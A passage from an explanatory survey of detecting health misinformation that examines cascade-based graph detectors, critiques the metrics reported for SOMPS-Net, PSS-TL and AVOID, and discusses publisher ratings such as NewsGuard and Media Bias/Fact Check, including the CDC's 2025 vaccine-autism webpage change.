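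No true cascade in the main dataset of Vosoughi and colleagues went deeper than 10, so a rule that flagged only deeper cascades would have had perfect precision there but missed nearly all the false news. DeVerna and colleagues found that 84,221 of the roughly 126,000 cascades, about two thirds, had no retweets.

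## Can spread be used early, when few people have shared a post?

In published tests, early spread has added little to what a detector can learn from the text. Most health posts never get enough shares to form a pattern, and by the time a false post does, many people have seen it. Most detectors that use spread are now graph neural networks. Tests of these networks often don't show whether the links between accounts help or only the information about each account and post does.

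### One update on a three-account cascade

A graph neural network gives every account in a cascade a list of numbers, then updates each list using the lists of the account's neighbours, much as DETERRENT does with medical terms. Suppose each account has just one number, the share of its earlier posts that promoted miracle cures. The herb seller has 0.9, a customer 0.6 and a teacher 0. The customer reshares the thistle-root post from the seller. The teacher reshares it either from the customer, which makes a chain, or from the seller, which makes a star. In a simple network, each account's new number is the average of its old number and its neighbours' numbers.

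| Account | Before | After, chain | After, star |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Seller | 0.90 | (0.9 + 0.6) / 2 = 0.75 | (0.9 + 0.6 + 0) / 3 = 0.50 |
| Customer | 0.60 | (0.9 + 0.6 + 0) / 3 = 0.50 | (0.6 + 0.9) / 2 = 0.75 |
| Teacher | 0.00 | (0 + 0.6) / 2 = 0.30 | (0 + 0.9) / 2 = 0.45 |
| Average | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.57 |

The network then multiplies each result by a learned weight, adds a learned constant and turns negative values into 0. With a weight of 2 and a constant of −0.6, the teacher ends up with 0 in the chain and 0.3 in the star. A second update would carry information from the seller to the teacher in the chain too. After the last update, the network averages the accounts' values, and a classifier turns the result into a score.

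A network that ignores links would start from the average of 0.50 for both shapes, so it could not distinguish them. The graph network can, but the difference is small. Replacing the teacher with a second herb seller would raise the starting average from 0.50 to 0.80, so in this example who shared the post matters much more than how they were connected.

### The graphs used for health news

*Graph-based Modeling of Online Communities for Fake News Detection* (Chandra, Mishra and colleagues, 2020) presents a detector called SAFER. Its graph links Twitter users to the articles they shared and to the users they follow. SAFER combines features of an article's sharers, computed by a graph network, with features of the article's text, computed by a RoBERTa model. It was tested on GossipCop, a collection of celebrity news, and on HealthStory, the news stories in the FakeHealth dataset. The HealthStory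 graph has 12,266 users, 1,291 articles and over 450,000 links. The table shows F1 for the fake class.

| Detector | GossipCop | HealthStory |
|---|---:|---:|
| Text only (RoBERTa) | 68.6% | 57.5% |
| Flag an article if its sharers mostly shared fake ones before | 77.2% | 8.2% |
| Graph only, best version | 89.7% | 46.9% |
| Graph and text, best version | 94.7% | 62.5% |

The graph was very useful for detecting fake celebrity gossip, but by itself it was almost useless for health articles. About 28% of the HealthStory articles are fake, so labeling every article fake would give an F1 of about 44% (2 × 0.28 / 1.28), and the graph-only versions scored 43% to 47%. Adding the graph to the text still raised the score by five points.

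Chandra and colleagues attribute the difference to what users share. In GossipCop, 38% of users shared only fake articles, compared with 10% in HealthStory, where 74% shared both fake and real articles. This may be partly because a "fake" story in HealthStory is one that expert reviewers rated poorly. Such stories often come from ordinary news outlets, so their readers have no reason to form a separate community. A graph might work better on outright hoaxes about cancer cures.

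*Divide-and-Conquer* (Min, Rong and colleagues, 2022) presents another design, PSIN. As Papanikou and colleagues describe it, PSIN splits the data into a tree of posts, a graph of users and a graph linking users to posts, processes each separately and then combines the results. A second classifier predicts the topic from the combined result, and training discourages features that help it do so. This is meant to keep the detector from relying on a topic such as vaccines, so that it works better when a new one appears.

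### What SOMPS-Net's 79% measures

Prasannakumaran, Srinivasan and colleagues (2021), in *SOMPS-Net*, set out to detect fake health news within hours of its first appearance on Twitter. They also used HealthStory, keeping the 1,492 stories that had at least one tweet and one retweet. Of these, 410 were fake. SOMPS-Net does not read the stories themselves. It uses:

- the words of the tweets and retweets about a story
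- 13 or 14 facts about each of the first 32 users to tweet the story and the first 16 to retweet it, such as the age of the account, its followers and its posts per day
- the overlap between these users' contacts
- the story's publisher, the publisher's average rating, the story's tags, its total tweets, retweets, replies and likes, and its lifetime in days.

SOMPS-Net measures the overlap between two users by counting the followers they share and the accounts they both follow, then dividing by the number of different accounts connected to either user. Suppose one user has followers A, B and C and follows D, while the other has followers B, C and E and follows D and F. They share B, C and D out of six accounts, so the overlap is 0.5. This measures how socially close the sharers are but not who reshared the story from whom, so SOMPS-Net has no information about the cascade's shape.

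The researchers trained on 75% of the stories and tested on 15% (about 224). They took the rival methods' scores from earlier papers.

| Detector | Accuracy | F1 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Dai and colleagues, word features | 0.720 | 0.735 |
| Dai and colleagues, neural network on the text | 0.742 | 0.730 |
| Dai and colleagues, replies and users (720 stories with replies) | 0.760 | 0.756 |
| SAFER | not given | 0.625 |
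| SOMPS-Net, publisher and totals only | 0.727 | 0.747 |
| SOMPS-Net, users and tweets only | 0.727 | 0.785 |
| SOMPS-Net, complete | 0.727 | 0.796 |

The paper's headline improvement of 17.1% is the percentage-point difference between SOMPS-Net's F1 of 0.796 and SAFER's 0.625. SAFER's F1 is for the fake class, but SOMPS-Net's cannot be for that class. Its accuracy of 0.727 means it misclassified about 61 of 224 stories. Even if it had correctly identified all of the roughly 62 fake stories, its F1 for the fake class would be at most 2 × 62 / (2 × 62 + 61), or 0.67.

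The 0.796 therefore seems to be the F1 for real stories, and a program that called every story real would score 0.84. If the accuracy and F1 come from the same predictions, SOMPS-Net caught about 71% of the fake stories, and about half of the stories it flagged were fake. That gives an F1 of 0.59 for fake stories, slightly below SAFER's.

Even this estimate is uncertain, because the published scores are inconsistent. All three versions have the same accuracy, which is almost exactly the share of real stories in the data. At that accuracy, F1 can be at most 0.67 for fake stories and at least 0.77 for real ones, so the publisher version's 0.747 cannot be the F1 for either class.

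The claim that SOMPS-Net detected fake stories with "79% certainty" after eight hours is based on the same kind of F1 score, which measures neither the chance that a flagged story is fake nor the share of fake stories caught. The score was about 0.75 with four hours of data, just under 0.80 with eight, and peaked at 0.807 with 20. All of these are below the 0.84 that results from calling every story real.

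It is also unclear whether the detector used only eight hours of data. Its inputs include a story's total likes and its lifetime in days, and Prasannakumaran and colleagues do not explain whether they cut these off at eight hours too. If they did not, the detector used information from after the eight-hour cutoff.

### Do the links matter?

Karn and Jensen (2025), in *The Impact of Data Characteristics on GNN Evaluation for Detecting Fake News*, compared five graph models with a plain network that averages the features of all the accounts and posts in a cascade and ignores the links between them. They tested the models on GossipCop and on PolitiFact, which is a small collection of political claims. The table shows accuracy with 95% confidence intervals.

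| Model | GossipCop | PolitiFact |
|---|---:|---:|
| GCNFN | 96.1% ± 1.6 | 82.7% ± 5.5 |
| GraphSAGE | 91.7% ± 1.8 | 76.3% ± 8.6 |
| GAT | 91.5% ± 3.9 | 82.1% ± 4.3 |
| GCN | 91.2% ± 1.7 | 70.5% ± 10.7 |
| GNNCL | 91.2% ± 6.3 | 80.7% ± 7.8 |
| No links | 90.8% ± 3.0 | 74.3% ± 7.4 |

On GossipCop, four of the five graph models were within a point of the network without links. GCNFN was five points ahead, but it also passes text features directly to its final classifier, so the links may not explain its lead. On PolitiFact, the intervals are too wide to rank the models.

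When the researchers then rewired the links at random but kept the features unchanged, accuracy on GossipCop stayed above 90%. When they shuffled the features between cascades instead, GAT and GraphSAGE did no better than chance. GCN and GNNCL still reached about 80%, possibly because they detected differences in size between true and false cascades. This fits Juul and Ugander's finding that size accounts for most of the apparent difference in shape.

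These cascades have little shape to learn from, since more than 75% of the accounts are one step from the original article. This is probably partly because Twitter's data attach every retweet to the original tweet. In artificial data where the classes differed only in shape, the graph models clearly beat the network without links, so they can use links that carry information.

In *Spectral Analysis of Fake News Propagation*, Cai and Zafarani (2026) tested detection from a cascade's shape alone, without text or account details. Their best accuracy was 59.7% on Weibo, compared with 47.9% for guessing, and 33.6% on Twitter16, which has four classes, compared with 23.0% for guessing. Some differences between fake and real cascades also reversed with size. Among small Weibo cascades, the fake ones were more concentrated around a few heavily reshared accounts, but among large cascades the real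 ones were.

Other studies found a bigger advantage for graphs. In *Graph Neural Networks for Misinformation Detection* (2026), graph models beat networks without links on all seven datasets. On FakeNewsNet, which contains GossipCop and PolitiFact, the main score was 79.3 (±2.1) for the best graph model and 66.9 (±29.3) for the network without links. The simpler network's score varied so much that some of its training runs probably failed. *Network Information Enhances Unreliable News Domain Detection* (2026) reports an advantage of about eight points for a graph model.

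In *MisinfoTeleGraph* (2025), a study of German Telegram messages, a graph model had a Matthews correlation of 0.95 and a text model 0.69. This comparison doesn't show how much the links alone helped, because the graph model also had other information that the text model lacked.

For health, the closest evidence is SAFER's weak graph-only result on HealthStory. It suggests that the sharing network is of little use for identifying poorly reported health stories, but it doesn't come from a comparison of the same features with and without links. Retraining SAFER on a randomly rewired HealthStory graph would be a simple way to test whether the links help.

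### Most posts have almost no cascade

Safarnejad, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Influential Factors in the Discussion Dynamics of Emerging Health Issues*, collected more than six million English tweets about Zika from 2016, about four million of them original posts. Over 70% of the original posts had no retweets, and only 2% had five or more. A detector that needed five retweets could have scored only about 80,000 of the four million original posts. These figures cover all tweets about Zika, so those for misinformation alone may differ.

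This matters less if the aim is to limit how many people see false claims, because the few large cascades reach far more people than a typical post does. But every large cascade starts small, so a detector that can score only large cascades identifies the most harmful posts after much of the harm has happened. Counting retweets also misses posts that many people read without sharing, and a patient who stops taking a drug after reading a post may never reshare it.

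### Waiting for data or acting early

Suppose a text detector catches 60% of false posts as soon as they appear. A second detector also uses spread and catches 80%, but it has to wait. If a platform stops showing every post that a detector catches, the share of views it prevents is

recall × share of views still to come

The text detector prevents 0.60 × 1, or 60%, of views. If half of the views have already happened when the second detector flags posts, it prevents 0.80 × 0.50, or 40%. It prevents more views than the text detector only if it flags posts before a quarter of the views have happened. A platform might still prefer to wait if doing so greatly reduced false alarms.

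The false Zika tweets described earlier took 5.6 hours on average to collect half of their retweets. At that pace, a detector that waited eight hours would act after more than half of the retweets had been made.

Waiting for a post to spread is useful only if it also makes detection more accurate. *Ahead of the Spread* (Gu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested detectors on articles from PolitiFact and GossipCop, giving them only the earliest part of each article's real spread. The table gives the accuracy of the best existing method in each group.

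| Evidence | PolitiFact | GossipCop |
|---|---:|---:|
| Content only | 88.0% | 87.8% |
| With the first 10% of interactions | 86.3% | 86.9% |
| With the first 30% of interactions | 88.6% | 88.1% |

With the first 10% of shares and replies, the best methods that used spread did slightly worse than the best content-only methods. With the first 30%, they did better by less than a point. The comparison is between different models, so it doesn't show what early shares would add to the best text detector. A percentage cut-off is also unrealistic, because nobody knows in advance how large a cascade will become. Ten percent could be two shares in a cascade of 20 or 100 in a cascade of 1,000. Fixed time limits, like those in the SOMPS-Net test, are closer to what a platform would face.

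### Models trained for incomplete cascades

One remedy is to build detectors that tolerate missing data. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Propagation Structure-Semantic Transfer Learning for Robust Fake News Detection*, start from the problem that errors in text and links can reinforce each other. If a cascade contains a wrong link, a graph network mixes one account's garbled comment into another account's numbers. Their detector, PSS-TL, tries to avoid this by training three networks:

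1. One "teacher" learns from the news text alone.
2. Another teacher learns only from a graph that links articles with users in common. If seven users took part in both of two articles, the link starts with a weight of at least 7, and training adjusts it.
3. A "student" reads both the text and the cascades, and training rewards it for matching the labels and both teachers' outputs.

PSS-TL was right on 93.2% of PolitiFact articles and 97.7% of GossipCop articles. Without the teacher that learns from links, the figures were 91.9% and 97.3%. The PolitiFact test set has about 62 articles, so the 1.3-point difference there is less than one article on average.

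The same paper tests PSS-TL on COVID-19 articles from CoAID. Its accuracy was 92.1% after training on PolitiFact and 89.5% after training on GossipCop. Only 18 of the 184 labelled CoAID articles are false, so a program that flagged nothing would be right about 90% of the time. The published percentages are consistent with a test set of 38 articles. In both cases, the accuracy and F1 together imply that PSS-TL correctly identified just two false articles, which is far too few to show that it works for health misinformation.

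Chen and colleagues also hid random parts of the cascades, and PSS-TL held up better than competing methods. But a young cascade is missing all of its later shares, not a random selection. An account with 50 resharers in the finished cascade would keep about 25 of them if half the links disappeared at random, but an hour after the post appeared it might have none. A test that cut cascades off at a set time would show more about early detection.

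### Simulated spread

Instead of waiting for real users, AVOID, the detector that Gu and colleagues built, has language-model agents act out the spread. It works as follows:

1. A BERT classifier reads the article. If it is confident, its verdict stands.
2. Otherwise, the program shows the article to a network of agents run by DeepSeek-V3, a language model. Their personalities come from clusters of real users' comments in the training data.
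3. Most agents can view, like, forward or comment on the article. A few "verifier" agents can also use fact-checking tools and broadcast warnings.
4. The agents' actions form an artificial cascade. A graph network reads it, and a classifier combines the result with the text.

With no real shares, AVOID was right on 90.8% of the PolitiFact articles and 89.3% of the GossipCop articles. It beat the best content-only methods by 2.8 points on PolitiFact, or about three articles in the test set, and by 1.5 points on GossipCop, or about 17 articles. The artificial cascades also resembled real ones on average. For PolitiFact, their average depth was 4.5, compared with 4.2 for real cascades, and their average structural virality was 2.9, compared with 2.8.

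Simulated users seem unlikely to replace evidence from real ones. When a real post spreads, a nurse may reply that the dose is dangerous, or a patient may report that the clinic in the story doesn't exist. The simulated users can draw only on the article, what DeepSeek-V3 learned in training and what the fact-checking tools return. The simulation may help a classifier use that information better, but it cannot add anything new about the post.

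One of the paper's examples shows that the simulation reflects the language model's judgement of a claim. A conspiracy theory about a coup led by Barack Obama spread widely on Twitter, but its simulated cascade stopped after a handful of agents. Gu and colleagues explain that the claim was too implausible for the agents to share, and that the model's safety training also discouraged sharing. This may help AVOID classify the claim as false, but in that case the useful evidence is the language model's judgement, which could be obtained more directly without simulating a cascade.

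A fairer test would give the same language model the same fact-checking tools and ask it directly whether the article is true. The published comparisons include several detectors that use language models, but none set up this way. DeepSeek-V3 is also much newer than the articles in PolitiFact and GossipCop, so its training data may include fact-checks of them. It would not include fact-checks of a rumour about a new disease. None of AVOID's datasets is specifically about health.

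### Faked engagement

Anyone who controls enough accounts can change a post's apparent spread, and small cascades are the easiest to change. In the three-account example, the average share of miracle-cure posts was 0.50. Two fake accounts with harmless histories would lower it to 0.30. In a cascade of 300 accounts with the same average, they would lower it only to 0.497. Accounts with bad histories could also share a hospital's vaccine advice to make it look suspicious.

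Fake accounts tend to make early detection harder. Prasannakumaran and colleagues cite research that found automated accounts especially active in the early spread of viral claims, and an estimate that Twitter had 23 million such accounts in 2017, or 8.5% of all accounts.

The available experiments measure related weaknesses rather than real attacks. On data like GossipCop, where Karn and Jensen found that features mattered more than links, an attacker would probably gain more from accounts with convincing profiles and posts than from an unusual pattern of reshares. With a classifier that relies on the shape of a cascade, Cai and Zafarani could push the score towards "fake" by moving one account at a time to a new place in the cascade, without changing its size. They did this to understand the classifier, but an attacker could use the same idea.

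One defence is to ignore accounts that share suspiciously often, but this also removes useful evidence. Chandra and colleagues left out users who had shared more than 30% of the articles in either class. When they lowered this limit to 10%, SAFER's best F1 on GossipCop fell from 94.7% to 82.3%. It fell to 77.3% at 5% and 72.1% at 1%. Many of the excluded users were presumably real people. Recognising automated accounts by their behaviour would be more selective.

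Another defence is to give unreliable links less weight. DECOR, a method that does this, raised a standard graph network's accuracy from 81.6% to 88.7% on PolitiFact and from 94.9% to 97.2% on GossipCop in tests by Chen and colleagues. These tests used ordinary noisy data, and an attacker who knew the method could adapt to it. Gu and colleagues leave simulated attackers to future work.

### Closed data

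Research on early spread needs complete cascades with exact times, and few researchers can get them. Safarnejad and colleagues obtained every public English tweet about Zika through Gnip, a data service, whereas Twitter's usual interface gave researchers a 10% sample. A random 10% sample has a 59% chance (0.9⁵) of missing every retweet of a post that has five, so most cascades this small would look like posts that nobody shared.

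Since Twitter restricted access in 2023, researchers have mostly had to reuse old datasets. Karn and Jensen, Gu and colleagues, and Chen and colleagues all relied on GossipCop and PolitiFact, which date from 2018 or earlier. The health stories in FakeHealth also end in 2018. A detector trained on these cascades learns how people used Twitter before the pandemic, before the site changed owners and before people could use language models to run convincing accounts.

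Platforms have much better data than outside researchers because they can record who saw a post and scrolled past it. Researchers would need these records to estimate how infectious a post is after its first few hundred views. Platforms may therefore be able to use early spread better than the published results suggest, but researchers cannot check this without the same records.

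## What does the publisher reveal about a health claim?

A publisher's record is a useful warning about its health articles, but it can't show whether any one of them is true. Professional raters mostly agree on which news sites are better. Their ratings help much less with posts that don't link to a rated site and with sites too new to have a record.

### How two services rate a site

NewsGuard, a US company, has journalists check each site against nine pass-fail criteria. Its *Website Rating Process and Criteria*, updated in April 2026, lists how many points each criterion is worth.

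| Criterion | Points |
|---|---:|
| Does not publish false or egregiously misleading content at a significant level | 22 |
| Gathers and presents information responsibly | 18 |
| Corrects errors | 12.5 |
| Separates news from opinion | 12.5 |
| Avoids deceptive headlines | 10 |
| Discloses ownership and financing | 7.5 |
| Labels advertising | 7.5 |
| Names the people in charge and their conflicts of interest | 5 |
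| Names its authors and gives details about them | 5 |

NewsGuard calls a site unreliable if it scores below 60. The first two criteria, worth 40 points together, bear most directly on whether a site's health claims are true. A site that failed both and passed everything else would score 60 and be rated "Credible with Exceptions". A site with accurate articles that never issued corrections, mixed news with opinion and hid its owner, editor and authors would score 57.5. These are extreme cases, since a site full of false claims will usually fail on corrections too, which would lower its score to 47.5.

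Media Bias/Fact Check scores four things from 0 (best) to 10 (worst) and combines them. Media Bias/Fact Check's *Methodology*, updated in August 2026, uses these weights:

factual score = 0.40 × failed fact-checks + 0.25 × sourcing + 0.25 × transparency + 0.10 × one-sidedness

In the rating method's own example, a site that scores 4, 6, 7 and 6 on its four items gets 5.45 overall, which counts as "Mixed". With no failed fact-checks, it would get 3.85 and count as "Mostly Factual". Small health sites may therefore get better ratings, because fact-checkers may never have looked at them. However, reviewers can add false claims they find themselves, and a site that promotes pseudoscience gets at least 5 on the first item.

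Reviewers have to read at least ten headlines and five full stories. If 30% of a site's articles were false and a reviewer picked five at random, the chance that all five were true would be 17% (0.7⁵). In practice, reviewers can read many more, and they search for problems instead of sampling at random.

### Agreement and criticism

*High level of correspondence across different news domain quality rating sets* (Lin, Lasser and colleagues, 2023) compared six sets of expert ratings covering 11,520 web domains. The correlations between pairs of sets ranged from 0.32 to 0.86. After the researchers filled in missing ratings statistically, a single underlying score accounted for 68% of the variation in the ratings. Natural News, a site known for promoting alternative medicine, ranked last.

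Raters still disagree about some sites. On a scale from 0 to 1, Media Bias/Fact Check gave Common Dreams 0.75, while a group of professional fact-checkers gave it 0.03. The raters also cover different sites. NewsGuard had rated 8,178 of the domains and Media Bias/Fact Check 3,216, but only 1,691 were in both sets, so the correlation between their ratings is not evidence about the rest.

Even when raters agree on the order of sites, researchers still have to choose a cut-off for low quality. A cut-off of 0.60 would class 80% of the domains in the fact-checkers' set as low quality, but only 29% of those rated by another organisation, Ad Fontes Media, partly because the two groups chose different sites to rate. A study's estimate of how much misinformation people share can depend heavily on whose list it uses.

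Merging lists reduces the effect of any single rater's quirks, but Lin and colleagues note that a bias shared by all the raters would remain. Merged lists can also overlap. Science Feedback's *Consensus Credibility Scores* draws on several lists, the largest of which covers 11,519 domains and is probably the Lin list. If so, agreement between the two merged sets would be weak evidence that either is accurate.

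The loudest criticism is political. In the conservative Washington Free Beacon, Sibarium's *A Media Watchdog Is Helping To Program AI Models* (2026) objects that NewsGuard rates Chinese propaganda as more reliable than many American news sources. Techdirt's *Newsmax Didn’t Like Its NewsGuard Rating, So The FTC Attacked NewsGuard* (2026), which takes NewsGuard's side, traces a dispute with the US Federal Trade Commission to a conservative broadcaster's anger about its rating. NewsGuard sued the commission, and appeals judges have asked NewsGuard's lawyer what harm the commission's investigation and an advertising-merger settlement caused, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Probes NewsGuard Over Harm From FTC Orders*.

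The best evidence on whether NewsGuard is biased comes from Lühring, Metzler and colleagues (2025), in *Best practices for source-based research on misinformation and news trustworthiness using NewsGuard*. They examined ratings of more than 11,000 sources in nine countries. Right-leaning US sources scored especially low, but the researchers' institute, the Complexity Science Hub (2025), reports no evidence that NewsGuard selects or rates them unfairly. The researchers' explanation is that small partisan sites often lack editorial practices and disclosures that the criteria reward. This is a fair answer to the claim that NewsGuard applies its criteria unevenly. It doesn't address the objection that the criteria themselves favour established newsrooms, or show whether the partisan sites' health articles are less accurate.

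Lühring and colleagues also warn against reducing the scores to "trustworthy" and "untrustworthy". With a cut-off at 60, a site's drop from 61 to 59 changes the label of every article it has published.

### Predicting the rating of an unrated site

A program can estimate a missing rating from a site's articles, for example by scoring a sample of them with a text classifier and averaging the results. It can also use the site's links, on the theory that unreliable sites tend to link to one another.

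Suppose the herb seller's site has no rating and starts at a neutral 0.50. It links three times to a wellness blog rated 0.10 and once to a hospital rated 0.90. The blog links once to the seller and once to the hospital, and the hospital links to neither. In one round of score-passing, each site's new score is half its old score plus half the average score of the sites it links to, counting a site once for each link to it.

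| Site | Before | Average of the sites it links to | After |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Herb seller | 0.50 | (3 × 0.10 + 0.90) / 4 = 0.30 | 0.40 |
| Wellness blog | 0.10 | (0.90 + 0.50) / 2 = 0.70 | 0.40 |
| Hospital | 0.90 | No links | 0.90 |

The herb seller's score falls, as it should, but the blog's rises to 0.40 just because it cites a hospital. Holding the rated sites' scores fixed would prevent that rise, but the herb seller could still raise his own score to 0.55 by adding four more links to the hospital. Passing scores from the linking site to the site it links to is harder to cheat. The herb seller's score would then depend only on the blog and end up at 0.30, unless he built a few respectable-looking sites to link to him.

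*Reliability Estimation of News Media Sources* (2024) applies more elaborate versions of this idea to a graph of news sites built from CC-News, an archive of news articles, and compares the estimates with NewsGuard's scores. Even a high correlation would not show how well such methods work on supplement shops and clinic blogs, which news sites may rarely link to.

Sites can also be connected by their shared audiences. Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Charting the Information and Misinformation Landscape to Characterize Misinfodemics on Social Media*, linked two sites whenever the same Twitter user had shared both, and gave more weight to links with more such users. Scores could pass along these links too. Bhadani, Flammini and colleagues (2020) propose using the political diversity of a site's readers as a sign of quality. According to Nieman Lab, they used NewsGuard ratings of 3,765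 sites and the browsing histories of 6,890 US residents. This may work less well for health, because a site selling cancer diets could easily attract readers from both left and right.

A program can easily find copied stories by looking for near-identical text. A site that keeps reprinting Natural News probably deserves a low score. But a site that reprints Associated Press stories doesn't necessarily deserve a high one, because low-quality sites often reprint them too, as Lin and colleagues point out.

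Language models can also rate publishers directly. In 2025, Kai-Cheng Yang and Filippo Menczer published tests of nine models from OpenAI, Google and Meta. The models' ratings had an average rank correlation of 0.79 with one another, but only 0.50 with human experts' ratings. The larger models more often declined to rate a site for lack of information, and the smaller ones made more errors. These models are now old, and newer ones are harder to test because NewsGuard has offered its ratings to AI companies since 2023. A model that agrees with NewsGuard may have had access to its scores. DeVerna and colleagues still warned in August 2026 that models which search the web may fail to recognise unreliable sources.

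### Hetero-SCAN

Hetero-SCAN, a detector from 2021, scores articles instead of sites. It puts articles, publishers and users into one graph and works roughly as follows:

1. Every article, publisher and user gets a list of numbers.
2. The program follows fixed types of route through the graph, called meta-paths. An article–publisher–article route, for example, would lead from the thistle-root article to the herb seller's other articles. An article–user–article route would lead to whatever else its sharers had posted.
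3. It turns the routes into numbers, taking into account when users engaged with the article, and combines them into one list for the article.
4. A classifier converts that list into a score.

A simple graph network would average all of an article's neighbours together. A model that keeps the types of route separate can learn, for example, that a bad publisher matters more than a bad sharer. But if every article's label comes from its publisher's rating, the route through the publisher always leads to articles with the same label, and the model can get a perfect score without learning anything about health.

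### When a site's rating becomes an article's label

Suppose a dataset contains 1,000 health articles from a poorly rated site, where 30% are false, and 1,000 from a trusted site, where 2% are false. Labelling every article from the first site false and every article from the second true mislabels 700 articles from the first and 20 from the second, or 36% of the total. The table compares two imaginary detectors.

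| Detector | Accuracy according to the labels | Accuracy according to the facts |
|---|---:|---:|
| Always recognises the publisher | 100% | 64% |
| Always recognises a false article | 64% | 100% |

Anyone choosing a detector by its test score would pick the wrong one.

ReCOVery labels COVID-19 news articles by the reliability of their publisher. Researchers who train text classifiers on it often treat "reliable" and "unreliable" as true and false. Because the collection covers only 60 sites, a classifier can learn their house styles instead, unless the test set contains only sites that are absent from training. The macro-F1 of 0.91 that Wahle and colleagues got on ReCOVery may therefore be weak evidence that a classifier can detect false claims.

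Reprinted stories make the problem worse. If a low-rated site and a high-rated one both run the same agency report on vaccine trials, the classifier receives the same text with opposite labels. The collection also leaves out sites with middling scores, where a publisher's rating is least informative, so the test is easier than the real task.

Researchers use site-level labels because labeling each article takes so much work. *Classification of worldwide news articles by perceived quality, 2018-2024* (2025) acknowledges that article-level labels would be preferable but notes that rating tens of thousands of articles by hand is hard. A compromise would be to train on site ratings and have experts label each of only a few hundred test articles. The training labels would still contain errors, but the test would show how much they matter.

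### How much health misinformation comes from low-rated sites?

Chen, Jiang and colleagues counted tweets that linked to sites Media Bias/Fact Check had listed as questionable or as promoting conspiracies and pseudoscience. Such links appeared in 12.7 million (about 0.9%) of 1.44 billion tweets about COVID-19 from January 2020 to April 2021. Prominent themes included hydroxychloroquine and alternative medicines.

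That figure doesn't measure how much of the conversation was false, because it includes tweets that link to accurate articles on unreliable sites or link to an article to criticise it. It also leaves out false claims that people typed, filmed or posted as screenshots. The denominator includes tweets without links, so the share among tweets with links must be higher.

*Misinformation and Polarization around COVID-19 vaccines in France, Germany, and Italy* (2024) found that at least one of the top 15 sites in each country's Twitter discussion of the vaccines had a low NewsGuard score (30 or less).

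The larger gap is posts that don't link to a rated site. *The Dawn of Decentralized Social Media* (2024) examined posts on Bluesky, a social network similar to Twitter. Only 8.7% contained a link, and NewsGuard had rated the linked site in 16% of those. A detector using these ratings could therefore score 1.4% of all posts. The figures cover every subject, and health posts may contain more links, but the share that could be scored would have to be many times higher to reach half. None of these studies checked the posts without links, so they can't show what share of false health claims those posts contain.

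Trusted outlets can also mislead with accurate stories. Jennifer Allen, Duncan Watts and David Rand estimated in *Science* in 2024 how 13,206 links about COVID-19 vaccines had affected US Facebook users' intention to get vaccinated. Stories that fact-checkers had flagged did more harm per view, but few people saw them. Unflagged content that encouraged doubts about vaccines had 46 times as much effect in total. One of the most viewed examples was a *Chicago Tribune* story about a doctor who died two weeks after his vaccination. Its headline could lead readers to infer that the vaccine killed him, which nobody had established. The *Tribune* scores 0.87 out of 1 in the merged ratings by Lin and colleagues, so judging the story by its publisher would have made it seem more trustworthy.

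### New, imitation and automated sites

NewsGuard's *News Reliability Ratings* reports that it covers more than 35,000 sources, which account for over 95% of online engagement with news. Lühring and colleagues checked three countries by hand and found that NewsGuard missed almost no news sites with substantial traffic there. The sites it misses are small or new, and a person selling a fake cure can register a new site in minutes. NewsGuard has a team that looks for such sites, because publishers of misinformation start new domains and change web addresses.

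A detector should have a separate "unknown" label for sites it has no rating for. Lin and colleagues compared six sets of site ratings, one of which came from a list of only unreliable sites, so they gave every unlisted site the top score of 1. The site whatdoesitmean.com wasn't on the list and got a 1, while the other raters gave it 0.11 or less.

Penalizing new sites causes the opposite error. Media Bias/Fact Check also publishes a credibility rating, which adds points for traffic and for ten years of existence. A site with a "High" factual record and a slight political lean would get 8 points (high credibility) if it were old and popular, but 5 (medium) if it were new and little visited. A hospital that launches a site during an outbreak would lose points in the same way.

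Someone who publishes on a large platform can avoid a site rating. NewsGuard gives no score to sites that mainly host users' unvetted content, and Lin and colleagues excluded YouTube, Facebook, WordPress and Medium from their analysis. A video by the herb seller on such a platform would have no publisher rating, so the detector would need evidence about his account.

An imitation site copies a trusted outlet's name, design and tone under a slightly different address. Operators of the Russian Doppelganger campaign did this with *Der Spiegel* and the *Guardian*, among others. Looking up the copy's exact address returns no rating, and a text classifier that has learned the real outlet's style might well score the copy as reliable. A better check is to compare the address with those of well-known sites. For example, "cityhospitol.org" differs from "cityhospital.org" by one letter. A person should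 review such a match before the site is judged an imitation, because honest sites can also have similar addresses.

Raters differ on how to treat sites run by AI. At NewsGuard, a site can lose 5 points for failing to disclose regular use of AI, and another 18 for poor oversight that leads to egregious errors. An otherwise faultless site with accurate but undisclosed AI articles could score 95. Media Bias/Fact Check may rate the same site "Questionable" if no human reviews what it publishes. The stricter rule seems more sensible for medical advice, where a single unchecked dose could injure someone, but raters can apply it only if they can tell from outside whether a person reviewed the articles.

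### When a health agency is the disputed source

Many detectors and datasets treat official health bodies as reliable by definition. But in November 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) changed its website to say that "vaccines do not cause autism" is not an evidence-based claim. A government spokesperson defended the new text as "gold-standard, evidence-based science", according to Media Bias/Fact Check's *CDC Promotes Unproven Vaccine–Autism Link in Website Reversal* (2025). The evidence supports the American Academy of Pediatrics, whose president responded to the change in Michigan Public's *The CDC revives debunked 'link' between childhood vaccines and autism* (2025) by saying that more than 40 high-quality studies of over 5.6 million people had found no link.

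A detector that always trusts the CDC would not flag the agency's revised page. CIDRAP's *Words matter* reports on a survey experiment with 2,989 US adults, published in *Science*, which found that the revised wording could discourage vaccination.

Downgrading the whole agency creates the error described earlier, in which accurate pages are given a bad label. *Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC)* (Van Zandt, 2017, updated October 2025) rates the agency "Questionable" and its factual reporting "Mixed", but notes that it still hosts reliable historical data and disease tracking. Under the site's rules, "Questionable" automatically means low credibility. A program that used this rating would therefore count against an accurate post about measles cases for linking to the CDC's figures.

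Public trust in a publisher cannot replace a rating of its reliability. A poll covered in PBS News' *Only half of U.S. adults trust the CDC’s public health recommendations* (2026) found that trust in the CDC among Republicans had risen from 63% to 67% in a year. Over the same period, many pediatricians stopped sending families to the agency for vaccine advice, Brown (2026) reports in *Pediatricians and Health Departments Sidestep Trump’s CDC on Vaccine Guidance*.

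For decades the CDC and the main medical associations relied on the same research and gave the same advice, so it hardly mattered which one a detector used. The Annenberg Public Policy Center notes that the public can no longer assume they agree. A detector could compare several bodies' current statements and send a claim to a human reviewer when the statements conflict. It would also need to save the date and text of each official page it relied on, because a post from 2024 may link to a CDC vaccine page that now contradicts it.

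## What does the account that posts a claim reveal?

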